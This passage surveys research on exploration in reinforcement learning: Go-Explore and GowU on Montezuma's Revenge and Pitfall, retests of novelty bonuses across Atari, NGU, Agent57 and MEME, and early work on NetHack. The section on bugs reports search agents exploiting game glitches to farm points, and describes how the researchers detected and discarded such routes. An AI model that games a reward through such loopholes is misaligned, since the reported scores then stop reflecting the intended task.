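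The trained network still saw only the screen, so look-alike rooms remained a problem. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues could not train a policy on the full-length Pitfall routes. They suspected that starting the agent in the middle of a route, with no record of the earlier rooms, made it hard to learn to use memory. They succeeded with routes about half as long, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494 points. By 2020 the average was 102,571, close to the maximum.

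On Montezuma's Revenge, the 2020 policies with domain knowledge averaged 1,731,645 points, above the human world record of about 1.2 million. The score exaggerates how much they explored. Every level after the third is nearly identical to it, so the policies earned most of their points by repeating what they had already learned.

### How GowU works

Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), a method by Mhammedi and Cohan at Google Research, replaces the archive with a moving population of 128 copies of the game, called particles, in four groups of 32. In Pitfall, each particle picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 10 to 20 decisions, stopping early if it scores or dies. GowU saves the state of each surviving particle, with a link to the saved state before it.

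A particle counts as dead if it loses a life or, in Pitfall, if it loses any points. In each group, GowU then picks the living particle with the highest score as the winner, breaking ties in favor of the one whose screen has the largest RND error. Points are so rare that RND error usually determines the winner. Dead particles restart as copies of the winner, while the other living particles continue. After 10 to 20 of these rounds, the whole group restarts from the current winner.

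If every particle in a group dies, each one rolls back to an earlier saved state, between one and four saves back in Pitfall. The particles can then retry an obstacle or escape a situation, such as a long fall, where death is already certain. The four groups share one RND model, so a place that one group explores becomes less novel for all of them. A group also jumps to the overall winner's state if its own best score is lower.

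Mhammedi and Cohan use an artificial tree of choices to explain why copying survivors helps. At each step along the correct path, half of the particles on it take a wrong turn into a trap. Two thirds of the particles already in traps die at each step. If x is the share of particles on the correct path, then x/2 stay on it, and a share x + (1 − x)/3 of the whole population survives the step. After copies of the survivors refill the population, the share on the correct path is

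x′ = (x/2) / (x + (1 − x)/3) = 3x / (2 + 4x)

The share starts at 1, falls to 1/2 and then 3/8, and approaches 1/4 without going below it. A single random walker would complete a 30-step path about once in a billion tries, while a population of 128 would keep an average of about 32 particles on it. Mhammedi and Cohan built this tree to suit the method, and they note that any fixed search strategy fails on some tree.

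Backward learning then uses GowU's routes as demonstrations. Each training run uses ten routes from ten separate searches. It splits each route into up to ten segments that end at rewards, so the agent can practice many parts of the game at once. The starting point moves back whenever the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. Once the starting point reaches the start of the game, the agent must succeed 95% of the time.

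The searches averaged 98,249 points on Montezuma's Revenge within 400 million frames and 54,440 on Pitfall within 600 million. The trained policies averaged about twice as many points, 196,312 and 101,972. The table compares them with the baselines that Mhammedi and Cohan chose and with other versions of Go-Explore. MEME descends from Never Give Up, and BYOL-Hindsight is a prediction-error bonus designed to ignore random outcomes.

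| Method | Domain knowledge in cells | State resets | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | No | No | 8,152 | −3 |
| MEME | No | No | 9,429 | 7,821 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | No | No | about 14,517 | about 16,211 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | No | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| GowU | No cells | Yes | 196,312 | 101,972 |
| Go-Explore (2020) | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with a return policy | Yes | No | 97,728 | 20,093 |
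| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 |

GowU also outscored the baselines on Venture, with 6,436 points against 2,583 for the best baseline, MEME. On Pitfall, GowU nearly matched the version of Go-Explore that used room numbers. But MEME and BYOL-Hindsight both outscored the version of Go-Explore without domain knowledge on Pitfall, so later bonus methods could find treasure, and saved states alone did not guarantee a better score.

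### Novelty as a guide instead of a reward

RND's prediction error served as the reward bonus in an agent that scored −3 on Pitfall, and as the tie-break in a search that led to a score of 101,972. Go-Explore similarly uses counts to choose where to search next instead of what to reward, though the formula for its selection weight is almost the same as that of a count bonus. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) points to an earlier agent that trained on a count bonus with the same domain knowledge as Go-Explore. That agent scored 12,240 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with more than 1.7 million for Go-Explore.

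A novelty reward has to change the policy before the bonus fades, and it must outweigh any penalties along the route. A search from saved states only needs RND's error to rank a few dozen particles at a given moment. The error's scale doesn't matter, so nobody has to choose a β, and a saved state remains available after its novelty has faded.

Ranking may also work better when rooms look alike. If a new room matches an existing Go-Explore cell, the search keeps the new state only if it has a better score or was reached by a shorter route. GowU lets a living particle continue through a familiar-looking room, at least until its group next restarts. This could explain why GowU got so much further in Pitfall without room numbers, but Mhammedi and Cohan did not test this explanation.

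They tested whether the search needs RND by picking the winner at random from the surviving particles. In eight runs on Montezuma's Revenge, this version failed to complete the first level. Survival alone is probably a poor guide in this game because a character can stay alive by waiting on a ladder. By their description, the random choice also ignored the score, which may have contributed to the failure. But the particles rarely differ in score, so the loss of the novelty signal is the more likely cause.

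A novelty signal alone was not enough either. When Mhammedi and Cohan kept RND but stopped restarting whole groups from the winner, the search did only slightly better than without RND.

Guiding the search by novelty does not solve the noisy-TV problem, as Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge. A particle facing a noisy screen might repeatedly win ties, and the search would keep copying it.

### What the scores prove

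State resets are the largest advantage that search had over the bonus agents, which had to play their way back every time. Go-Explore's Pitfall search with domain knowledge ran for 4 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues calculate that it would have needed more than a trillion if it had replayed each route from the start. None of these papers includes a fair test of search against intrinsic reward, which would give an RND agent the same resets and backward training. The scores show that resets and guidance by novelty work very well together, but not how much each contributes.

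Ecoffet and colleagues reply that some problems require an agent to cope with randomness while it learns, for example when it has to learn in the real world, while others require only that the finished policy cope with it. In the second case, they see no reason to give up the advantages of a simulator, and robots usually train in simulators anyway. They suggest separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem. Mhammedi and Cohan make a similar defense, and add that AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, also relied on search that returns to earlier positions.

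In their 2020 work, Ecoffet and colleagues also answered the objection experimentally by training a policy to return to a chosen cell, following the stored route one cell at a time, with sticky actions throughout. This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall without any resets, so Go-Explore can work without them, at least when it has domain knowledge. The version without resets scored only a fifth as much on Pitfall as the version with them, but it trained on fewer frames and was still improving when the run ended.

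Determinism is a second advantage. Except in the version with a return policy, Go-Explore searched a game without sticky actions, so it could find routes that depend on perfect timing. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the risk with a robot that must cross a busy highway. A search that saves its progress will eventually get across by a series of lucky steps and prefer that route to a longer one over a bridge, although no policy could repeat it safely. Randomness during the search does not remove this risk, because GowU searched with sticky actions but also saved lucky progress. Despite this risk, both methods produced policies that scored well in randomized tests of Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge.

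GowU's rules also remove some of Pitfall's difficulty. An agent that explores using bonuses has to learn that a small penalty may be worth taking to reach a distant treasure. GowU deletes any particle that loses points, so it cannot learn from penalties to stand still. It also turns off the 20-minute timer during the search by rewriting two bytes of the game's memory. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that the death signals are easy to obtain and far simpler than the hand-designed rewards that many agents need. They restored the timer and the original rewards for policy training and testing, so the final score of 101,972 was achieved under normal rules. However, the search settings differed between games, and their claim to use no domain-specific knowledge fits these rules less well than it fits the novelty signal.

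The baseline scores came from other papers with different training budgets, and Mhammedi and Cohan estimated BYOL-Hindsight's scores from a graph. A GowU policy for Montezuma's Revenge needed ten searches of 400 million frames each, then 15 to 20 billion frames of backward training. That total is at least nine times RND's budget, but less than the 30 billion frames used to produce a Go-Explore policy.

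Comparing the searches alone is more informative. After 100 million frames, GowU's routes on Montezuma's Revenge averaged 48,444 points. Go-Explore's search without domain knowledge averaged 24,758 after 2 billion frames, even though it also had resets and played the easier deterministic game. GowU's advantage over Go-Explore therefore does not come from resets or a larger search budget. Ordinary reinforcement learning starting from saved states doubled the scores afterwards.

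### The bugs that search found

Programs that search this thoroughly for points also find bugs in the game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a certain sequence of actions lets the player stay indefinitely in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 2019, 57 of Go-Explore's 100 searches without domain knowledge completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed such routes before training policies. Mhammedi and Cohan's evaluation program discards any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of 1,000 points.

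GowU found another bug that nobody had documented. If the player jumps from a rope onto a skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, as if the player had opened a door. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can repeat this forever. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector that uses the screen image to recognize the room and the jump, and they marked as dead any particle that used the bug. The detector adds more game-specific knowledge to the search.

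They did allow policies to wait for the key to reappear, which they consider a normal feature of the game. Some of their highest-scoring policies move back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returns, instead of collecting keys from distant rooms. Waiting eases the key shortage that RND agents handled badly, so part of the high score comes from this shortcut rather than from exploring more of the pyramid.

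The software that runs the Atari games for researchers had other bugs. It prevented a player on the last life from moving to the next level of Montezuma's Revenge. The version of Go-Explore with a return policy had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, so it often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck there. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore ended each of its games at the first death. They also found that the score counter rolled over at one million points, which the software treated as a penalty of a million. No earlier agent had come close to that score.

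## Do the bonuses help on the rest of Atari?

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are two of the roughly 60 Atari games that researchers commonly use, and a bonus that helps in one game may do nothing, or do harm, in others. The most thorough test gave the same learning agent several different bonuses, one at a time, and ran each version on 60 games. The bonuses helped a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge but rarely elsewhere. Later agents that adjust how much they explore beat the average human on every game in a standard set of 57, but the bonus seems essential in only a few of those games.

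### One learner, six ways of exploring

Early bonuses were hard to compare because each was tested with its own learner, training length and game settings. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues held all of these fixed in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019). In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2021), they extended the test from about a dozen games to 60 and checked whether new settings or longer training changed the result.

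Every agent used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. Four of them each added a different bonus: RND, ICM, CTS pseudo-counts or PixelCNN pseudo-counts. The two kinds of pseudo-counts come from different density models. CTS is context tree switching, the model that Bellemare and colleagues used, and PixelCNN is a neural network that models images.

The other two agents had no bonus. One used epsilon-greedy alone, with the share of random actions falling from 100% to 1% over the first million frames. The second used NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how strong the noise should be. The four bonus agents also used epsilon-greedy.

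Each agent trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions. Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual in the field. They left out the techniques that earlier papers had combined with their bonuses, such as RND's two value estimates. The table gives final scores, averaged over five runs, for the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards, followed by seven others.

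| Game | Epsilon-greedy | CTS | PixelCNN | RND | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall | −5.3 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −1.8 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
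| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 11,821 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Tennis | −0.1 | 23.0 | 23.2 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Yars' Revenge | 44,143 | 43,173 | 47,749 | 56,794 | 45,821 | 52,570 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 3,232 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 12,133 | 12,396 | 2,675 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
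| Elevator Action | 75,946 | 0 | 67,752 | 76,118 | 75,606 | 81,142 |
| Enduro | 2,153 | 2,185 | 2,171 | 2,176 | 32 | 2,264 |

### The hard games

On Montezuma's Revenge, three of the bonuses reached about 5,000 points, more than six times the epsilon-greedy score. RND scored 5,189 after 100 million frames, about the same as the older CTS pseudo-counts, which scored 5,119. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues' agent scored 3,439 after the same number of frames, using much the same CTS bonus with an older learner. The newer learner was therefore associated with a gain of about 1,700 points, compared with 70 for replacing CTS with RND, although other settings also changed between 2016 and the retest.

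Ali Taïga and colleagues conclude that the recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may be due more to better learners than to new exploration methods. That is plausible for the progress from one bonus to the next. But bonuses still help in this game, since the same learner scored only 780 without one.

On the other six hard games, the bonuses brought no visible gain, and epsilon-greedy clearly beat them on Gravitar. Ali Taïga and colleagues point out that these games were called "hard" because DQN with epsilon-greedy did badly on them. Some of them are much easier for the stronger learners developed since. Catacora Ocana and colleagues similarly complain in their overview that most methods for sparse rewards work only in games with particular features.

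However, some of the six games could hardly have shown a difference between the agents. All the agents scored close to 34 on Freeway, about as high as any agent gets, and none managed to score on Pitfall. On Solaris, where random play scores about 1,236 and an average human 12,327, only NoisyNets scored far above random. That leaves Gravitar, Venture and Private Eye, and the Private Eye scores are very unstable. PixelCNN led that game with 26,765 points after 100 million frames but had only 12,211 after 200 million, while epsilon-greedy rose from 12,285 to 26,039. The retest is therefore good evidence that the bonuses didn't solve these games, but weaker evidence that they can't help.

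### The easy games

In games where points come easily, a bonus adds little and can distract the agent. CTS did worse than epsilon-greedy on most of the easy games that Ali Taïga and colleagues examined closely, while RND and ICM roughly matched epsilon-greedy.

The bonuses often did worse than epsilon-greedy across the full set of 60 games. Counting every difference, however small, RND scored higher than epsilon-greedy on 25 games, PixelCNN on 24, ICM on 22 and CTS on 18. NoisyNets scored higher on 44, although it did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that the bonuses' gains and losses roughly cancelled out across all the games, and that the gains weren't concentrated in the hard games.

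A few of the losses were severe. RND lost almost four fifths of the score on Chopper Command, and CTS never scored on Elevator Action. ICM scored 1,683 points on Enduro after 50 million frames, but only 32 by the end of training. Ali Taïga and colleagues don't explain these individual failures. A persistent bonus that outweighs the game's points could cause such a collapse, but so could unstable training.

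Some games clearly favored a bonus. Both pseudo-count methods almost always won at Tennis, while epsilon-greedy ended with a score near zero. CTS did best on Seaquest and RND on Yars' Revenge. All four bonuses beat epsilon-greedy on James Bond, although Chen and colleagues had found that RND hurt a PPO agent in that game. Whether a bonus helps in a given game can therefore also depend on the learner.

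### New settings and longer training

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have favored bonuses that were too strong for the other games. To check this, Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q*bert and Breakout. CTS improved on some of these five games, including Seaquest, and both methods kept their large advantage on Montezuma's Revenge. Neither did better on easy games outside the tuning set.

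Retuning gave RND the same bonus weight as before, β = 0.00005, so the original weight can't have been specific to Montezuma's Revenge. For CTS, it reduced the weight from 0.0005 to 0.0001. In both cases the selected weight was the smallest in the new search, so an even smaller one might have worked better on easy games. But as β approaches zero, the agent becomes the epsilon-greedy agent, so smaller values would mostly reduce the harm from the bonus rather than produce new gains.

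Ali Taïga and colleagues also extended training to a billion frames on the hard games and on five easy games from the original Atari training set. Scores on the easy games kept rising with every method. On the hard games they mostly levelled off or fell, and on Montezuma's Revenge only RND benefited from the extra training. The bonus may have faded by then, so that the agent explored only through the 1% of its actions that were random.

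### Three kinds of overfitting

Overfitting here means that a method's success depends on choices that suit the test game and little else. It can happen in three ways, and the retest is a better check on some than on others.

A method might fail on other games because researchers tuned its settings on only one. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested this by retuning CTS and RND, but they did not retune PixelCNN or ICM. Poor settings don't appear to be the main reason that CTS and RND fail elsewhere.

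Researchers can also design the method itself around one game, and later tuning won't undo that. RND lets the intrinsic return continue after death because this helped in Montezuma's Revenge. The retest left out such features, so it can't show whether they help in other games. It does show that the bonuses alone help most in the game that guided their development. This could mean that their design was overfitted to that game, or that few Atari games need so much exploration. A fair test would try a bonus on hard games that its designers had never used.

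Finally, a paper can credit a bonus with points that came from a better learner or more frames. The retest checks for this best because it held both fixed. RND's apparent lead over pseudo-counts almost disappeared, and several games that had seemed to need a bonus turned out not to. But the retest used only one learner, so it can't show how the bonuses would work with others.

### Would another learner change the result?

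Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make bonuses redundant. Rainbow stores past experience and replays the most surprising parts more often. If the agent reaches a key once, it can learn from that moment many times, so it has less need for a bonus that sends it back. This may explain why Rainbow manages without a bonus in games where rewards are rare but random play sometimes finds them. Replay can't help when the agent has never found a reward, as in Pitfall. Rainbow also left some room for improvement, since NoisyNets did better than epsilon-greedy in most games.

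Experiments with other learners gave similar results. Chen and colleagues compared PPO with and without RND across Atari. They estimated a 0.49 probability that the agent with RND would do better (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so the bonus made no difference overall. Their own method, EIPO, uses a bonus but requires the policy to remain optimal for the extrinsic reward. It was more likely than not to beat each method they compared it with. This suggests that part of the problem is how agents combine the bonus with the game's points.

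Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested RND with a third learner, R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN), which has a memory and collects experience from 256 copies of the game. They trained it for 35 billion frames, 175 times as many as in the retest. RND raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 2,300 to 10,400 and also helped on Gravitar, Venture and Space Invaders. But it lowered the score on Private Eye from 32,500 to 19,500 and also lowered scores on Solaris, Q*bert and Beam Rider. Each game had only three runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, RND was not a general improvement, even with a different learner and far more training.

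Another reply is that the retest didn't use RND as Burda and colleagues built it. Their full system scored 8,152 on Montezuma's Revenge, but with PPO, extra techniques and about ten times as many frames. The retest evaluated only the RND bonus. On other games, the full system's results were also mixed. It scored about 3,900 on Gravitar and 3,300 on Solaris, well above Rainbow with epsilon-greedy. On Private Eye it scored 8,700, a third of Rainbow's score, even though Rainbow used a tenth of the frames.

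Ali Taïga and colleagues acknowledge that their billion-frame runs used settings chosen for 200 million frames, and that settings chosen for the longer runs would probably have produced higher scores. But they argue that a good exploration method should not need retuning just because it trains for longer.

### Never Give Up: two kinds of novelty and 32 policies

All four bonuses in the retest measure lifetime novelty. Never Give Up (NGU), the agent that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built on R2D2, adds episodic novelty. It converts each screen into features with an inverse model like ICM's and stores them in a memory that it empties after every episode. It then compares the current features with the ten most similar entries. Each comparison gives a similarity K, and the episodic bonus is

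r_episodic = 1 / (√(ΣK) + 0.001)

K is 1 for an exact match and about 0.001 for an entry at the typical distance, so ten exact matches produce a bonus of about 0.3, while ten entries at the typical distance produce about 10. The bonus is a count bonus in which similar screens count as partial visits.

The lifetime factor that multiplies this bonus compares RND's error on the current screen with its average error:

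α = 1 + (error − average error) / standard deviation

With α kept between 1 and 5, a screen whose error is two standard deviations above average gets triple the episodic bonus.

NGU's single network represents 32 policies, with values of β from 0 to 0.3. The exploratory policies use a lower discount factor, since their bonuses arrive constantly. The β = 0 policy, which produces the reported scores, gives more weight to later points and can use what the network has learned from exploring.

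NGU averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, where it visited about 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before finding its first treasure. On Private Eye it scored 100,000, three times the score of R2D2 without a bonus. The lifetime factor didn't always help. In a simpler version of NGU with one exploring policy, removing the factor cut the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised the Pitfall score from 9,400 to 15,200, though the Pitfall runs varied widely. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that lifetime novelty was a poor guide on Pitfall because the rooms look alike, the screen shows a timer, and RND draws the agent toward danger.

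Having many policies helped the agent in some easy games. The single-policy version lost at Pong with a score of −9.4, while the version with 32 policies scored 19.6 out of a possible 21. But NGU still did worse than R2D2 on Breakout and Beam Rider. Across the 57 games, NGU beat the average human on 51, while R2D2 without any bonus did so on 52.

### Agent57: learning how much to explore

NGU gives all 32 policies the same amount of playing time, whether or not they are useful in the game at hand. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, let the agent choose among them. Before each episode, a simple learning rule called a bandit picks a policy, and so a value of β and a discount factor. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of

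average game score + 1/√N

where N is the number of times it has used that policy in the last 160 episodes. The second term favors policies that the bandit has rarely tried. Old results drop out of the calculation, so the choice can change as the agent improves. On James Bond, for example, Agent57 preferred exploratory policies at first and later switched to policies that looked further ahead for points.

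Agent57 also uses separate networks to estimate future points and future bonuses. In a small test world, the agent starts in a room that is empty except for one coin, and touching the coin earns a point but ends the episode. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty avoids it and visits the rest of the room. A single network had trouble learning both policies when the bonus was large, and separate networks learned them much more reliably. In the Atari game Surround, using separate networks raised the agent's score from the level of random play to nearly optimal.

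Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the average human on all 57 games. It passed that mark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. Skiing is hard because of delay rather than exploration, since the penalty for missing a gate comes only at the end of the run. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the highest Agent57's bandit could select, a reward 1,000 decisions away keeps about 90% of its value, compared with 5% at NGU's maximum of 0.997.

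The most useful comparison is with an R2D2 agent that uses a bandit to choose its discount factor but has no bonus. It beat the average human on 54 games, failing to do so only on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye.

| Agent | Novelty bonus | Games above average human, of 57 | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | None | 52 | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
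| R2D2 with RND | Lifetime | – | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| NGU | Episodic and lifetime | 51 | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |
| R2D2 with bandit | None | 54 | 3,000 | 0 | 40,700 |
| Agent57 | Episodic and lifetime | 57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | 79,716 |
| MEME, 200 million frames | Episodic and lifetime | 54 | 2,863 | 574 | 64,145 |
| MEME, 1 billion frames | Episodic and lifetime | 57 | 12,437 | 46,735 | 100,799 |
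| Average human | – | – | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |

### MEME: the same bonus with a faster learner

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues kept NGU's bonus and Agent57's bandit but rebuilt the learner. Their agent, MEME, beat the average human on all 57 games within 390 million frames, 1/200 of the number Agent57 needed.

The most important change was to how value estimates spread from one decision to earlier ones. Agents such as DQN base each update on an older copy of their network, which keeps training stable but slows it down. MEME uses the current network instead, but ignores an update if the current estimate is already far from the older copy's and the update would push it further away. MEME also trains all its policies on every episode, whichever policy played it.

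After a billion frames, Agent57 scored 200 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 274 on Pitfall, while MEME scored 12,437 and 46,735. Since both agents use essentially the same bonus, nearly all of this difference must come from the learner. If a paper had introduced a new bonus along with MEME's learner, the improvement could easily have been credited to the bonus.

MEME's scores in the table come from games without sticky actions, which probably explains why they are higher than the scores Mhammedi and Cohan list for it. With sticky actions, MEME still outscored the average human on all 57 games, but needed 505 million frames. Its average scores also dropped slightly, which Kapturowski and colleagues attribute to the inverse model. When the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose, the model trains on the wrong action label.

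### How far these agents answer the criticism

Agent57 and MEME show that an agent with a bonus doesn't have to fail at easy games. Both used one group of settings for all 57 games and could turn the bonus down where it didn't help. The bonus may still lower scores on some games, since R2D2 with a bandit and no bonus outscored Agent57 on 44 of the 57. Many of those differences are small, and some games were close to their maximum score, but a count of games above human level doesn't show any of them.

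Results from the two agents don't show that bonuses help widely, either. The comparison with R2D2 suggests that a bonus was necessary for human-level play in only three games. Kapturowski and colleagues tested MEME's learner one part at a time but didn't test MEME without its bonus, so their results don't show how much the bonus adds.

Results on Pitfall and Private Eye are evidence against the idea that bonuses help only on Montezuma's Revenge. RND did not improve R2D2 on either game, while NGU's combined bonus brought large gains on both. The retest's negative result may therefore apply to lifetime bonuses more than to bonuses in general. Private Eye is the more convincing case, because the researchers chose some of NGU's settings on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and tuned MEME on eight games that included those two but not Private Eye.

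No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the retest across Atari with newer bonuses. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) came close, comparing PPO, RND, NoisyNets and a new method on 57 games, but its agents trained ten times longer on Montezuma's Revenge than on the other games. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares bonuses by how diverse the resulting exploration is. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* includes a control without a bonus, but focuses on how two episodic bonuses interact with different kinds of memory.

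## NetHack: a game where almost every state is new

Unlike Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game, so an agent almost never meets the same situation twice. When researchers first tried RND on NetHack, it helped somewhat in the opening levels, but agents trained on its bonus alone made no progress. Later methods got further by using a language model to choose which events to reward.

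### The game

NetHack, released in 1987, is a turn-based game in which the player guides a hero through a dungeon drawn in text characters. To win, the hero must go down more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the top and then cross five final levels to offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) puts an expert's winning game at tens of thousands of turns and an average winning game at hundreds of thousands.

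The broad plan of the dungeon stays the same from game to game, but the game generates the map of each level at random and moves many of the landmarks. For example, a character called the Oracle can be on any level from five to nine. Simulated dice rolls decide fights. The hero sees only part of each level, and some doors and passages stay hidden until the hero searches in the right place. Death is permanent, so a player who dies starts again at the top of a new dungeon.

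Players also need to know a lot, since the game has more than 450 kinds of items and 580 kinds of monsters. Even experienced players rely on guides written by others. Küttler and colleagues give the example of Medusa, who lives on an island and kills anyone who meets her gaze. The water around the island can ruin the hero's scrolls, and it may contain a kraken that drowns swimmers. The hero can cross by freezing the water with magic, then wear a towel as a blindfold or use a mirror to reflect Medusa's gaze back at her. The hero must already be carrying these items, so a towel may become useful only thousands of turns after the hero picks it up.

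### The NetHack Learning Environment

The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) connects learning agents to NetHack 3.6.6 without changing the game's rules. At each step the agent receives a 21-by-79 grid of symbols, the hero's statistics and possessions, and any message on the screen, such as "You kill the newt!" It then chooses one of 93 actions. The game runs quickly because it has no graphics to draw. Küttler and colleagues measured about 14,400 steps per second on a laptop, compared with 900 for Montezuma's Revenge.

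NLE has seven tasks. In the staircase task, the agent has 1,000 steps to find the stairs down from the first level. The pet task also requires the hero's kitten or dog to be alongside. Other tasks reward eating, collecting gold, uncovering new parts of the map or raising the game score. In the hardest task, the agent gets a reward only if it reaches the Oracle.

Küttler and colleagues would consider the whole game solved when an agent wins ten games in a row with randomly chosen characters, in dungeons it has not trained on. The longest human streak they found was 61 wins, though not necessarily with random characters. They thought ten wins in a row were out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future, so they recommended comparing agents by their average score over 1,000 new games. Their rules allow any kind of training but forbid saving and reloading during the test.

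Testing agents on new dungeons also shows whether they have merely memorized their training maps. Agents trained on a small set of dungeons did well in those and badly in others. The gap was small only with at least 1,000 training dungeons.

### Why novelty says little here

NLE's statistics include the turn number, so nearly every observation is new and a count bonus of 1/√N is almost always 1. The agent gets the same bonus for opening a door as for pacing up and down. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that never died would collect a return of 100 either way, so the bonus rewards staying alive.

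Even with the turn number removed, a wandering monster or a lost hit point makes an observation new. A coarser count could ignore such details, but somebody has to decide which ones matter, and counts of map positions kept across games are misleading in a new dungeon. Küttler and colleagues doubt that Go-Explore's downscaled screens would work in NetHack, where one character can be the only difference between a harmless creature and a deadly one.

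Bonuses for prediction error face the noisy-TV problem, since even a perfect model of the game couldn't predict its dice rolls. Chameleons add to the randomness by repeatedly turning into random animals or monsters. They became a more common cause of death as NLE agents got deeper into the dungeon, perhaps because the agents had rarely seen the forms the chameleons took. A prediction-error bonus would reward agents for seeking out these encounters.

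For these reasons, Küttler and colleagues expected that neither novelty nor surprise would be enough to make progress in NetHack. They tested only RND, which doesn't try to predict the game's random outcomes and can give similar screens similar bonuses.

### The RND baseline

Küttler and colleagues trained separate agents for four characters, with five runs for each setting. The agents trained for a billion steps, with a new dungeon for each game. They used a network with memory and could only move, search, kick and eat. The table gives the results with the task's own reward alone, then with RND added.

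| Task and measure | Monk | Tourist | Valkyrie | Wizard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase: success | 77% → 91% | 50% → 57% | 75% → 91% | 80% → 67% |
| Pet: success | 62% → 74% | 26% → 49% | 63% → 82% | 67% → 70% |
| Score: points | 748 → 780 | 11 → 219 | 573 → 647 | 314 → 352 |
| Score: dungeon level | 5.4 → 5.4 | 1.1 → 2.6 | 4.8 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 3.5 |
| Eat: steps survived | 1,254 → 1,102 | 423 → 404 | 1,713 → 1,421 | 1,181 → 808 |
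| Oracle: success | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.02% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

RND helped most in the two short tasks that involve finding the first staircase, although it made the wizard worse at one of them. In the score task, the monk, valkyrie and wizard scored 4% to 13% higher with RND but got hardly any deeper. The tourist, a weak character, gained far more. It barely left the first level without RND, so the bonus may have kept it from settling on a policy of staying there. All four characters did worse at the eating task with RND. Küttler and colleagues don't explain this, but a bonus for unfamiliar observations could well distract an agent from the routine of hunting for food.

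Even without a bonus, the agents found the first staircase in 50% to 80% of games, which is surprisingly often for a task with a single distant reward. Random levels probably helped, because the stairs sometimes appear close to the hero and the agent can build on that early success in harder levels. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge never gives an agent such an easy start. The NetHack agents even learned to kick open locked doors, although a misplaced kick at a wall can kill the hero.

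Agents trained only on RND's bonus made no significant progress through the dungeon, even when every game started from the same random seed, so changing dungeons can't be the whole explanation. In Montezuma's Revenge, where new rooms usually mean progress, agents explored most of the first level with the same bonus alone. In NetHack, an agent can see plenty of unfamiliar things without learning to fight, eat or find the stairs.

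Küttler and colleagues also found that the bonus often collapsed early in training, so they slowed the predictor's learning by a factor of 100. The bonus can shrink even though almost everything in the game is new, because RND's predictor can learn what NetHack screens look like in general, and its error then falls even on dungeons it has never seen. The agent learns little about where to go if nearly every screen earns a very small bonus, as may happen with a learned measure, or the maximum bonus, as would happen with an exact count.

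### Motif: asking a language model what matters

People who have read about dungeon games know that finding a hidden door is good, but an agent starting from nothing has to learn this by trial and error. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) takes this kind of knowledge from a language model and turns it into an intrinsic reward. The language model only compares the short messages that NetHack displays on 10% to 20% of its screens, and never plays the game.

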